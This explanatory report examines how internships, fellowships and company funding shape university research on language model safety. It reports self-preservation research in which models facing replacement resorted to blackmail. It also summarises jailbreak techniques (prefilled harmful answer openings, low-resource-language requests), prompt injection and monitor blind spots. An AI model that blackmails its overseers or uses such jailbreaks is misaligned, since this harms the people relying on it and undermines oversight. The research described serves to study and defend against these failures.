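# How company internships and lab affiliations shape university research on language model safety

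## What industry ties are and how they could change what academics study

Universities and AI companies both research the safety of large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the two groups of researchers overlap. Doctoral students intern at the companies for a few months, professors write papers with company staff, and some university labs run experiments using money or computing time from firms that sell AI. These ties might distort results, as they have in drug research. They might also affect problem selection, the choice of which questions to research.

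Yong Zheng-Xin, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, is a simple case of industry ties. Yong has interned at Meta and collaborated with researchers there, and now studies at Brown how training a model to reason affects its safety across languages. Yong also discovered that requests in languages with little text for a model to learn from, such as Zulu, can get past GPT-4's refusals. Time at a company can also lead to a joint paper. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety technique and lists its first author at both Meta and Carnegie Mellon University and the other six at Meta. A CV and a byline don't show whether the company shaped the research question in either case or the student arrived with it.

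A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give output that its developers trained it to refuse. Alignment research is the wider field of making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, which includes refusing dangerous requests. Refusal training can fail once a harmful answer has begun. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) wrote the first 25 tokens (word fragments) of a harmful answer for the model and let it continue. Refusal rates fell from about 100 per cent to under 10 per cent.

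An industry tie is any employment, internship, fellowship, grant, computing credit or co-authorship that links an academic to a company. One person can have several at once. Sizhe Chen, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, works on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence against it. Four of its six authors gave Meta as their affiliation, Chen's adviser David Wagner gave Berkeley, and Chen gave both. Chen also lists research funding from Meta and Google for 2024 to 2026, and NVIDIA's profile page, *Sizhe Chen*, lists an NVIDIA fellowship.

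Dual affiliation means holding both a university post and a company post, but a double byline like Chen's could equally come from an internship or a sponsored project. *Any-Depth Alignment* lists University of Chicago and ByteDance addresses for its first author, and a footnote reading "Work done at ByteDance Seed" at least shows where the work happened. "Fellowship" is also ambiguous. It can mean a grant to a student, like Chen's NVIDIA award, or a funded placement of several months in which outsiders do research with a company's mentors without being its employees.

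Other ties do not appear in the byline. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) credits NVIDIA's academic grant programme, in its funding statement, for time on the company's processors. *JULI* (2025), another jailbreak paper, acknowledges support from OpenAI, IBM and an Accenture fellowship alongside US government agencies and philanthropic funders, so it is hard to tell which funder supported which idea. A count of ties therefore needs to include acknowledgements as well as affiliations, as *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) does. Companies also sponsor the conferences where this research appears, but this falls outside the definition because it links a firm to an event rather than a person. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that there is little research on such sponsorship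 beyond case studies, mostly in medicine and public health.

### Three kinds of safety work

A product defence is a technique that the owner of a commercial model could adopt to make it resist misuse or behave better. In one such technique, backtracking, Zhang, Chi and their co-authors used pairs of safe and unsafe answers to train a model to produce a special reset marker once its answer turns harmful. Software then discards everything before the marker, so the user sees only the new answer. On 1,033 test prompts, the share of unsafe answers from Meta's Llama-3-8B fell from 5.3 to 1.5 per cent. The team also simulated a production system and measured two effects that a product's operator would want to know about. The first usable word arrived about a second later, and the same hardware produced 12 per cent less output.

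Long-run alignment work is research on how future models might fail, and it has no immediate use in a product. One example is a theoretical study of whether a model far more capable than its overseers would let them switch it off.

Deployment harm research studies harm from the ordinary use of a released product, such as dependence, misinformation or biased decisions. A fairness audit of a commercial model is one example. In *Study*, an article for MIT Sloan, Eastwood quotes the MIT researcher Neil Thompson as saying that one way to audit a company's model is to build another to compare it with, which takes resources.

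Safety research is often divided more coarsely. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that corporate research favours work done before release, such as alignment and testing, over problems after release, such as bias. "Alignment" here covers both jailbreak filters and theories about machines that don't exist yet. These need to be separated to tell whether companies steer academics towards usable defences.

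Some work fits two kinds. Partway through an answer, the stronger version of *Any-Depth Alignment* inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, then uses a simple classifier to read the model's internal activity at that point. The classifier separates harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5 per cent accuracy, even though the model would otherwise have continued the harmful ones. This is a product defence, but it also shows that a model's internal activity can contain information its output doesn't reveal, which interests people who worry about future models hiding things. This report sorts papers by the use their experiments test, so it counts this one as a product defence. It places a paper under two kinds only if the paper tests both uses.

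### A short history, to 2023

For decades, universities mostly did basic AI research while companies mostly worked on applications. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* attributes the erosion of this division to a few firms with better access to data, computing power and staff. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Thompson quantified the change in a 2023 article in *Science*, which Eastwood summarises. By then, roughly 70 per cent of people with a PhD in AI were taking jobs in industry, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier. Company models were on average 29 times larger than university models. In 2021, US government agencies outside the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research, the same amount Google had spent on its subsidiary DeepMind in 2019.

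The cost of building models rose just as steeply. According to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 on its first transformer, the design behind today's language models, and almost $200 million in 2023 on Gemini Ultra.

Industry involvement in conference papers also grew, mainly through collaboration with academics. AI100, a Stanford project, reported that by 2021 nearly a third of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had an affiliation with one of the world's 500 largest companies. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) searched 10,772 papers from three conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found that the share written by companies alone had barely changed. The share with both academic and company authors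 rose by about 3.6 percentage points a year, while the purely academic share fell by 2.9. *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) covered many more journals and conferences and found that academia still produced the vast majority of AI publications.

### How a tie could change the question

An industry tie can change what a researcher studies without anyone giving an order. An intern joins a team for a few months, and the mentor may propose a problem the team already wants to solve. It is hard to know how often this happens in safety research, because papers list their authors but not who thought of the question.

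The prospect of a job could affect what students study even if they never intern. Chawin Sitawarin studied the security of language models under Wagner at Berkeley until 2024, went to Meta as a postdoctoral researcher, and joined Google DeepMind in 2025 to work on AI security and privacy. A new PhD student who sees careers like this one has a reason to choose a subject that companies hire for, but may not act on it. Sitawarin may also have wanted to do this work all along.

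Models and computing credits steer research when they are available for some questions but not others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) used Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama-2 because their safety training came closest to that of leading proprietary models. Outsiders could examine in detail only the models that companies chose to release. Ahmed, quoted by Today in the Markets, said that many of the researchers his team spoke to had abandoned lines of work because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete.

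The best documented example of data access shaping what a field studies comes from social media. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that platforms gave academics some data on what users did and almost none on how the ranking algorithms worked. As a result, research concentrated on users' behaviour and neglected the design of the product. The situation with language models is only partly similar. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, whose internal parameters the developer has published, and try to jailbreak it, but companies keep the records of how millions of people use their chatbots. If this is right, outsiders can study jailbreaks and defences far more easily than dependence on chatbots, and some of the pull towards studying product defences would exist even for academics with no industry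 ties.

Publicity is a weaker, or at least less certain, way for industry ties to change what academics study. Färber and Tampakis found that papers with a company author receive significantly more citations and considerably more attention online. Academics need citations, so they may drift towards the results that companies publicise. But companies hire researchers who are already successful, as Hagendorff and Meding warn about their own, similar result, so the attention may be due to the researcher rather than the company. Academics also promote their own work. *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) presented the Berkeley and Meta defences to readers of the website AIhub.

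A contract can also give the sponsor the right to review research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a collaboration between academics and Meta staff on the platform's effects on the 2020 US election. Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called the result "independence by permission". In a later project on teenagers' well-being, the selected laboratories receive data from Meta but may not ask which specific posts the teenagers saw. That question matters because Meta's own research had found that teenagers with body-image problems saw about three times as much content bordering on eating disorders as others did. A sponsor with this control can prevent a finding by declining the study that would have produced it, rather than suppressing it afterward. All of this evidence is about social media, though, and doesn't show whether interns and fellows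 in language model safety work under comparable terms.

### Influence, selection and shared interest

If academics with ties write more product defences than academics without them, the ties may have changed their interests. The difference could also be a selection effect, in which people already interested in a topic seek out ties.

Chen's record at first looks like selection, because Meta seems to have found a topic Chen was already working on. Chen, Wagner and two others published *StruQ*, an earlier defence against prompt injection, in February 2024, eight months before *SecAlign* and without that paper's Meta co-authors. Before language models, Chen had worked on attacks and defences for image-recognition systems.

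*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reported that the earlier defence, *SecAlign*, had made the model less useful. On a test of web navigation, an undefended Llama model with 70 billion parameters completed 62.2 per cent of tasks, and the same model with *SecAlign* completed 45.9 per cent. The new training recipe raised this to 59.5 per cent, and the team released the defended models under commercial licences. The topic had stayed the same, but the standard of success had moved towards what a business running AI agents would need. Meta's involvement may have caused this shift, but agents were spreading quickly in those months, and a team with no company in it might well have made the same change.

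Academics may also study the same topics as companies because both are interested in them. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026), which studies automated attacks, had Canadian government funding and computing time from Canada's Digital Research Alliance, and is intended to contribute to stronger safeguards. Academics can evidently want to work on jailbreaks without a company paying them to. One paper can't show how much of this work they would do without any company funding.

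Companies may also follow academics. *SecAlign* describes OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, a method that trains a model to obey higher-priority instructions over lower-priority ones, as a generalisation of *StruQ*, and says that OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini. But Chen has a stake in that description, and OpenAI could have developed the more general method without drawing on *StruQ*. Hagendorff and Meding's counts show that company papers began using the words "adversarial" and "reinforcement" about two years before academic papers did, which could mean that academics copied companies. It could also mean that both were responding to the same discoveries and companies had more people to work on them.

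Industry funding can also influence a field without changing any scientist's mind, through what Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection". A firm chooses from a varied pool of scientists, funds the ones whose approach suits it and then leaves them alone. The funded scientists publish more, win promotion and become the editors and reviewers who judge everyone else. Something like this happened in heart research, where drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. A study showing that interns kept the interests they arrived with would therefore rule out only part of the worry about industry influence.

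Separating these explanations requires evidence about timing and a comparison group. Researchers could track students' topics before and after an internship and compare them with the topics of applicants who narrowly missed a place. If the two groups diverge only after the internship, selection is a poor explanation for the difference. Researchers could run a similar test when a company suddenly opens or closes a programme, or withdraws access to a model. Project proposals and interviews could show who suggested a research question, and the dates of the first papers on a topic would help show whether companies or universities studied it first. To detect industrial selection, researchers would need to know whom companies turned down and what happened to those people's research topics.

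There is little direct evidence of these kinds on internships in safety research. Hagendorff and Meding, writing about machine learning as a whole, said one can "assume" that company ties mostly affect research agendas, and that finding out whether they do would take in-depth qualitative research. They counted affiliations and acknowledgements, which can show that a tie exists but not what the academic would have studied without it.

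## PhD internships and the move from university to company

An internship is often a doctoral student's first tie to industry. The student spends about three months, usually over a summer, in a company's research group and then returns to the university. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Patel, Rexford and colleagues, 2019) describes the practice. It is a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, a US group that represents computing researchers. Three of its four authors worked at universities and one at Microsoft. They spent a year interviewing senior academics, company staff and government officials, and they acknowledge that they had no detailed objective measures of the changes those people described.

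### How an internship works

Companies compete for interns partly on pay. Patel and colleagues say, without giving figures, that firms had recently raised intern pay relative to the research assistant's salary a student would typically earn by staying in the university lab. Interns also get to know a possible employer and work on problems that a university lab may never come across.

The white paper doesn't cover who picks the project, and this probably varies. Three months leaves little time to both find a question and answer it, which favours problems the host team has already defined. But a student with an established topic could look for a team working on it.

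Companies can also control what their researchers publish. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023), a study of AI researchers with two employers, lists publication oversight committees, contract terms, duties to work with product teams and pressure to patent among the controls a firm may use. Yue is writing about corporate research in general, and a lab might be stricter or looser with interns. Interviewees told Patel and colleagues that some company agreements limit what professors may disclose, which can make it harder for professors to tell students and colleagues about their company ties.

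Bylines don't always reveal an internship. A count of affiliations misses interns who list only their university, and those who list only the company look like staff.

### Students' focus and professors' agendas

Patel and colleagues say that internships often shift a student's focus away from the PhD. They mean the student's attention more than the research topic, and they think the three-month limit lets advisers keep this under control. They worry more about the longer arrangements that had started to grow out of internships, such as contract work, extended placements and company staff co-supervising a thesis. Some of these begin simply because the student needs more time to finish work begun during the internship. But a student who depends on the company's data or computers may need to stay on good terms with it to graduate.

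The main concern about research topics in the white paper is that students who work on company problems may move from long-term research to short-term results that benefit the firm immediately. In safety research, that would mean more work on product defences and less on long-term alignment. Patel and colleagues present this as a risk, but they did not compare what students studied before and after working with a company.

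Professors' agendas could change in a similar way. Professors with company roles had typically consulted one day a week, plus the summer, but by 2019 many were splitting their time equally or spending four days a week at the company. A firm that pays for most of a professor's week may expect research that fits its products and deadlines, possibly from the professor's students too. Patel and colleagues had heard of students quietly complaining that they saw less of their adviser because they did not work on company-related problems. Other students may choose such problems to get more of the adviser's time. If so, a company can affect the topics of students who have never worked for it, although the evidence is anecdotal.

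The interviewees also described benefits. Companies face important technical problems that professors may not know about, and they have engineers, data and computers that universities lack. In 2019, training one model the size of BERT, an early Google language model, cost tens of thousands of dollars on rented processors. A student whose topic changes after an internship may therefore have found a better question, or one that was feasible only with the company's help.

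### How common the ties are in language research

Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, measured industry's presence in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They took 78,187 papers published between 1965 and 2022 from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and used software to search the affiliations and acknowledgements for the names of the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange. The share of papers with at least one author from these companies rose from 1.5 per cent in 1995 to 5 per cent in 2017 and 14 per cent in 2022. At EMNLP, one of the largest conferences, it rose from 3 per cent to about a quarter in a decade. These figures are probably too low, because the list left out private companies such as OpenAI.

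Company authors tended to write about subjects close to their employer's business. Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, concentrated on dialogue systems, and Alphabet, which owns Google Translate, published many papers on machine translation. But Microsoft published on all 15 of the most common topics. An intern's likely subject would therefore depend a good deal on the company.

Affiliations miss most internships and grants, so Abdalla and colleagues also examined CVs by hand. They randomly picked a different author from each paper at ACL 2022, the field's flagship conference. Of the 701 people selected, nine asked to withdraw and the team could not reach another eleven, which left 681. Five team members then searched for each person's website or CV and recorded current and past company jobs, internships, and grants or awards from companies.

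Among students with information online, 74 per cent had interned at a company or won an industry scholarship. The figure was 81 per cent in the United States, 75 per cent in China and 65 per cent in Europe. Of the faculty with information online, 66 per cent had received industry funding, with a wider gap between the United States (72 per cent) and Europe (38 per cent). The smaller gap among students could mean that younger Europeans are more open to industry money or more dependent on it, but Abdalla and colleagues caution that they looked at a single conference. The student figure combines internships with scholarships, so it doesn't show how many students had been interns.

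These percentages depend heavily on how the coders handled missing information. They wrote "No" if a CV looked complete and mentioned no company, and "Unknown" if it seemed to leave things out. They coded a senior professor who listed no grants as "Unknown", since someone with a 20-year career has almost certainly won some, but a student with a full CV and no grants section as "No". The percentages exclude everyone coded "Unknown". If that left 60 students out of 100, the 74 per cent would represent about 44 students, and the true number among all 100 could be anywhere from 44 to 84. Abdalla and colleagues say that the missing cases may not be random, and that people with many industry ties could be either less or more likely to put a CV online.

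The coding was also somewhat unreliable. When another researcher recoded 20 of the authors, the two coders agreed on whether a person had done a company internship 71 per cent of the time, and on the exact list of companies only 43 per cent of the time. Most disagreements arose because one coder had found an internship that the other had missed.

Despite these problems, the survey suggests that company ties are normal for students who publish at the field's main conference. This makes it harder to find out whether ties change what people study, because the comparison group of students without ties would be fairly small. Students who avoid companies may also have had different interests from the start.

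### From conference paper to company job

Many of the students later take permanent jobs at companies. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses online professional profiles to trace the education and careers of about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 5 per cent were at one of six "top firms" (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) three years later, and 26 per cent were in tenure-track posts, the university jobs that can become permanent. For the 2020 graduates, the figures were 11 and 15 per cent.

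Each paper that a student published at an AI conference before finishing a PhD was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance of starting work at a top firm, an increase of about 9 per cent over the average. Papers in other areas of computer science were associated with a higher chance of a tenure-track post. But this could be a selection effect, because students who already want to work at Google may choose to write AI papers.

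Miserocchi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the paper from its author's ambitions using the records of ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews and rejected submissions. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020 and were not already at a top firm, they compared those whose paper ICLR accepted with those whose paper it rejected.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed after the conference. The share working at a top firm rose by about 4.6 percentage points among rejected authors and about 7.0 points among accepted authors. The 2.4-point difference is the estimated effect of acceptance. A hiring boom that raised both shares equally would not change this estimate.

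The subtraction is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel paths without ICLR's decision. This was doubtful at first, because accepted authors had much better reviews and were more likely to have worked at a top firm in earlier years. The researchers therefore gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in review scores, age, education and past jobs. The estimated effect then rose to 4.4 points. For students and postdocs, it averaged 5.7 points over the three years after the conference and reached 9.4 points by the third year.

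Luck plays a large enough part in conference reviewing to make this comparison reasonable. Miserocchi and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS in which a second round of review rejected 60 per cent of the papers that the first had accepted. However, accepted papers still had slightly higher average scores after the weighting, so some of the effect could come from better work.

Acceptance also made students and postdocs 10 percentage points more likely to be working for one of that year's ICLR sponsors within three years. Sponsors pay between $5,000 and $100,000 for a booth and the chance to hold recruiting events. Most of the rise came from the six top firms, which sponsor the conference almost every year, so it is hard to separate the effect of sponsorship from their general appeal as employers. For the other sponsors, the rise was only about 1 point within a year. There was no rise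 for companies that sponsored ICLR only in the year before or after, which suggests that meeting recruiters in person helped a little.

Acceptance moved male students and postdocs towards top firms but did not help them get tenure-track jobs. For women, the only lasting effect was to help them get tenure-track jobs.

This gives students a good reason to publish at AI conferences, but doesn't show which subjects companies reward. The data don't distinguish between papers on jailbreak defences and fairness audits, and either might impress a recruiter.

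### What researchers publish after they leave

Miserocchi and colleagues then compared people who moved to top firms with people who moved to tenure-track posts, over the five years before and after the move. Those bound for top firms published about 0.50 papers a year just before they moved. By the fifth year after the move, their output had fallen by 0.28 papers a year relative to the tenure-track group, or 57 per cent of their earlier rate. The relative fall was 46 per cent for AI papers and about 65 per cent for other computer science papers. By a rough calculation, this means 1,050 fewer AI papers a year and 1,978 fewer in other areas.

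This comparison is weaker than the one based on ICLR because researchers who went to top firms had been increasing their output faster than the others before they left. The estimate exaggerates the loss if they were publishing more in order to get hired, and understates it if their output would have kept accelerating at a university. After the move, they also became more likely to write an AI paper in the top tenth by citations, so their work did not become less influential by every measure.

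Security had one of the largest declines in published work, and the researchers warn that this leaves fewer independent people to examine systems that handle sensitive data. They suspect that much of the missing research continues inside companies, unpublished. The same could happen in language model safety. If a former academic builds a jailbreak defence into a product and never writes it up, a count of papers would show one fewer safety researcher, even though the amount of work on product defences had not changed.

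The study has other limits for a reader interested in safety. Its six top firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, so a student who went from Berkeley to Anthropic would not count as having moved to a top firm. The figures on first jobs end with the graduates of 2020, two years before the term "large language model" first appears in the team's sample of AI papers. Miserocchi and colleagues measured careers and output, and left most questions about topics for later work. They expect the move to industry to reduce research on public-interest subjects such as bias and fairness, a category that would include much of the research on deployment harms, but they had not yet tested this.

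Pay helps explain why researchers leave universities. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records. Between 2001 and the end of their data, earnings for the top 1 per cent in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Akcigit and colleagues found that moves out of universities sped up around 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer. Researchers who moved published less and patented more, so this separate set of records also shows a fall in publications.

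### Professors with two employers

Facebook promoted dual affiliation heavily in 2018. By then it had hired at least a dozen AI researchers into split posts, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, spent 80 per cent of his time at the company and was also a professor at New York University.

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and two other professors argued in a blog post called *You Cannot Serve Two Masters* that the arrangement harms students and holds back research. Simon DeDeo, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, objected to the questions that companies ask. He told Axios that an academic might study how social media changes the way people think, while the company that owns the network might ask whether people who post sad things use the product for longer. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, suggested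 that professors split their time equally between university and company. The critics Axios spoke to would have preferred companies to pay for professorships, fellowships and grants, but those are also industry ties, and a company can choose which topics it funds.

LeCun rejected the charge of a "brain drain". In an interview reported by GeekWire, he presented the programme as a partnership with universities, and Facebook said it avoided taking too many people from any one department. Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who spent most of his week at Facebook, told Axios that researchers there chose their own agendas, could publish results that reflected badly on the company, and spent less time applying for grants. Malik worked for Facebook, but his account may well be accurate, since industrial selection would leave researchers as free as he described.

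Yue's study comes closer to testing whether a company changes a researcher's topics. For each of 3,965 AI researchers with dual affiliations, it compares papers written with a company team to papers written with a university team, which removes much of the selection effect. Papers with company involvement received an average of 115 citations and others 38, but most of this gap came from the quality of the researchers whom companies hire. For the same researcher, company involvement raised citations by 12 to 44 per cent, depending on the calculation.

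The same person was also more likely to work on computer science, engineering or language processing with a company team, and less likely to work on problems from medicine, biochemistry or physics. Yue takes this as evidence that firms steer research towards their commercial interests. But a professor may instead be sorting existing ideas between two jobs, taking the speech recognition project to Google and keeping the medical one at the university. The company papers would then look different even if the professor's overall interests had not changed. These categories are also far too broad to separate product defences from other safety work.

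Yue's theory is still useful for safety research. A researcher chooses among projects that each have some scientific value and some value to the firm. If the same project is best on both counts, the company adds resources without changing the choice. Yue's example is Geoffrey Hinton's work at Google on distillation, a way of getting a small model to perform like a large one. The idea came from Cornell nearly a decade earlier, and the work continued Hinton's academic research, but it also suited a company that wanted AI to run on phones. Many jailbreak defences are probably like this. A company would be more likely to change the choice of someone whose best idea had no use in a product, such as a theoretical alignment researcher or a person studying whether users become dependent on chatbots.

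Yue's results probably don't apply directly to interns. Interns stay for a few months and have less power to refuse a project, but they are also still forming their interests. Neither Abdalla and colleagues nor Miserocchi and colleagues tracked what students worked on after an internship.

Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that professors disagreed about whether split posts had become less common. Some saw no change, but Bari, of New York University, thought they had declined because companies were offering millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

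### The loss of academics in 2026

Several well-known professors left for AI companies in 2026. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on leave in March, according to a report by The Information, summarised by Zhang Yaqi for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply that year. In the past, a professor might spend time in industry and bring the experience back to students. Gonzalez expects most colleagues now on leave to stay, because it would be hard to give up the companies' resources and return to a lab with very little equipment.

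Chandar and Frazier (2026) argue in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. Researchers inside the labs use models months ahead of anything the public can see. The median researcher at OpenAI, they write, gets 3.1 days' worth of work from AI agents for each day of human labour. As more academics move to the companies, fewer people outside them understand the technology well enough to oversee it. Chandar and Frazier chose to stay at Stanford and the University of Texas, so they have some stake in the value of independent work. Their argument doesn't depend on companies changing anyone's topic, since a security researcher who joined a lab would no longer be available as an outside critic even if they kept studying the same attacks.

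How much this matters depends on what outsiders need to know. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, pushed the company to share internal data on how people use ChatGPT. But *AI poaching*, a Washington Post story reprinted in Jewish World Review, reports that Mishkin also had to explain to policymakers that a worker's chats would give them only partial information about job losses. They might learn more by watching a company reorganise its work around AI, which an academic can do without joining a lab. Working inside a company matters more for research on jailbreaks. An outsider can attack a model once it is public, but by then the company's own researchers may have been testing its successor for months.

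## The Anthropic and OpenAI safety fellowships

In December 2024 Anthropic announced a pilot programme that would fund 10 to 15 outsiders to do safety research for six months. Fellows would work full time with Anthropic's researchers without becoming employees. Anthropic had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year and thought such work sped up progress on its safety priorities. It aimed the pilot mainly at mid-career engineers and scientists who wanted to move into the field, though students could apply if their coursework left them 40 hours a week for research. Anthropic wanted every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author.

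The first Anthropic fellows were due to start in March 2025. By late 2026 Anthropic had taken more than 200 fellows, and placements had shortened to four months. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it offered $3,850 a week, or roughly $65,000 in total, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows work from shared offices in Berkeley or London, or remotely, and must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

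Fellows mostly use open-weight models and public APIs, which let any developer send requests to a company's model. Other researchers can therefore repeat most of their experiments. But fellows who have only these tools can't study Anthropic's unreleased models or its records of how people use Claude.

Anthropic gives closer access to scholars who help improve its product. Its advert for a *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, which closed in October 2026, offered philosophers, economists, lawyers and others $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, with access to frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tools. These fellows will write tests and training environments for Claude in their own disciplines, and will earn 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the safety fellows.

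The safety fellowship also recruits people who might otherwise start a doctorate. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school at the University of Southern California, recommended the programme to students graduating that December. Unlike a doctoral intern, a new graduate who takes a fellowship may have no university post to return to. Anthropic says successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, but doesn't say how many were academics.

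### How fellows get their topics

Anthropic says openly that mentors pitch its fellows projects that fit the company's research priorities. Each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor, so the choice is limited to questions that someone at Anthropic wants answered.

A fellow's topic can be very close to the mentor's own work. Jack Lindsey works at Anthropic on interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal activity. Lindsey's team had developed the Jacobian lens, a way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. A fellow, Kola Ayonrinde, then led a project to improve it. The original method weights measurements from many positions in a text equally when averaging them, so the noisy ones spoil the result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) sorted the measurements into clusters and learned weights that mostly discard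 the bad clusters. They also adopted an improvement from a separate method, the R-lens, and released their code.

Doctoral students often extend their advisers' methods too, so this isn't in itself a sign of commercial pressure. But a professor's priorities don't normally depend on what an employer sells.

Anthropic also influences topics before any mentor makes a pitch, by choosing whom to admit. It advertises for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and would be interested in a full-time job at the company. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) repeats an estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applicants. The estimate is second-hand, but even if the true rate is several times higher, the company can fill its places with people who already share its view of which problems matter, which would be a form of industrial selection.

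With so many applicants, researchers should also be able to compare fellows with people who narrowly missed a place. Anthropic and Constellation, the Berkeley organisation that manages the fellowship's applications and interviews, probably have the records to do this.

### What fellows have worked on

In January 2025, two months before the first cohort was due to start, Anthropic's alignment researchers published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of problems they hoped others would work on. It describes research they expected to be useful for making AI developers' future systems safer. Much of the list is about measuring what models can do, how well aligned they are and what they are "thinking". It also covers AI control, or safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to cause harm. Other topics include resistance to jailbreaks and scalable oversight,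 the problem of supervising models that know more than their supervisors.

Several of the projects Anthropic now cites as examples of fellows' work fit the list closely, although Anthropic did not write it as a plan for the fellowship and said it lacked the capacity to work on many of the problems itself. Anthropic's researchers wanted tests of ability that track real-world impact, and fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The researchers also wanted better ways to monitor models, and another fellowship project, SLEIGHT-Bench, is a collection of transcripts that expose blind spots in leading monitoring systems.

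This match is only weak evidence that the company steers its fellows. The headings cover much of technical alignment research, so fellows could easily have chosen the same subjects without seeing the list. Nothing in the headings suggested subliminal learning, one of the programme's best-known results.

The clearest example of a product defence is a method for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. It uses a handful of observed attacks to block the whole class they belong to. Anthropic says the method became a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to models that might help someone make weapons capable of mass casualties.

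Anthropic credits this method to a fellow, and it is the best example of a fellow's research reaching a product, but it may predate the fellowship. Anthropic's alignment blog lists a November 2024 article on rapid response to jailbreaks, four months before the first cohort was due to start. If this is the same work, the "fellow" was probably one of the earlier outside collaborators.

Model spec midtraining is also a product defence. Fellows trained models to understand the document that sets out how they should behave, which helped later alignment training carry over better to new situations. SLEIGHT-Bench and Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test other models in simulated situations, are harder to classify because they find faults but don't fix them. They are closer to product defences than to long-run alignment work, since developers can use them to check current models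 and monitors.

The study of subliminal learning had no such direct use. In one experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misalignment can also spread this way, even when the data is carefully filtered, but only if the teacher and student share the same base model. This is a concern for any company that trains one model on another's output.

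Another group of fellows put 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict between goals, models from different labs resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. This was long-run alignment work at the time, since it tested how future agents might fail and supplied no defence. But in *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Anthropic's researchers used the same kind of misbehaviour to study how well safety training generalises. Research without an immediate use can become useful to a product team quite soon, especially when the team and the mentors work for the same company.

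Anthropic published these two projects even though they reflected badly on commercial models, which counts against the idea that fellows work only on things that help sell Claude. But this is a fairly weak test of the fellows' independence, because Anthropic argues publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and evidence of a model blackmailing people in a simulation supports that argument. The company would find it harder to welcome a finding that Claude makes its users dependent.

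None of the projects described here is deployment harm research. The cryptocurrency study comes closest, but it measured what criminals could do with AI, not ordinary use of a product. It also suited Anthropic's interests, because the company describes the security fellowship as a way to speed up the use of AI in defending code and already uses Claude to find vulnerabilities in its own code.

Anthropic chose these examples, and a full count of fellows' papers might look different. The programme has also widened, and by September 2026 USC Viterbi was advertising five tracks. One covers economics and policy and could produce research on deployment harms. Two others cover reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems, which are not specifically safety topics.

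### How many publish and how many stay

Anthropic said in its advert for the 2026 cohorts that over 80 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40 per cent had received a full-time offer. By late 2026 it was reporting that over 65 per cent of fellows had published work and over 35 per cent had joined the company.

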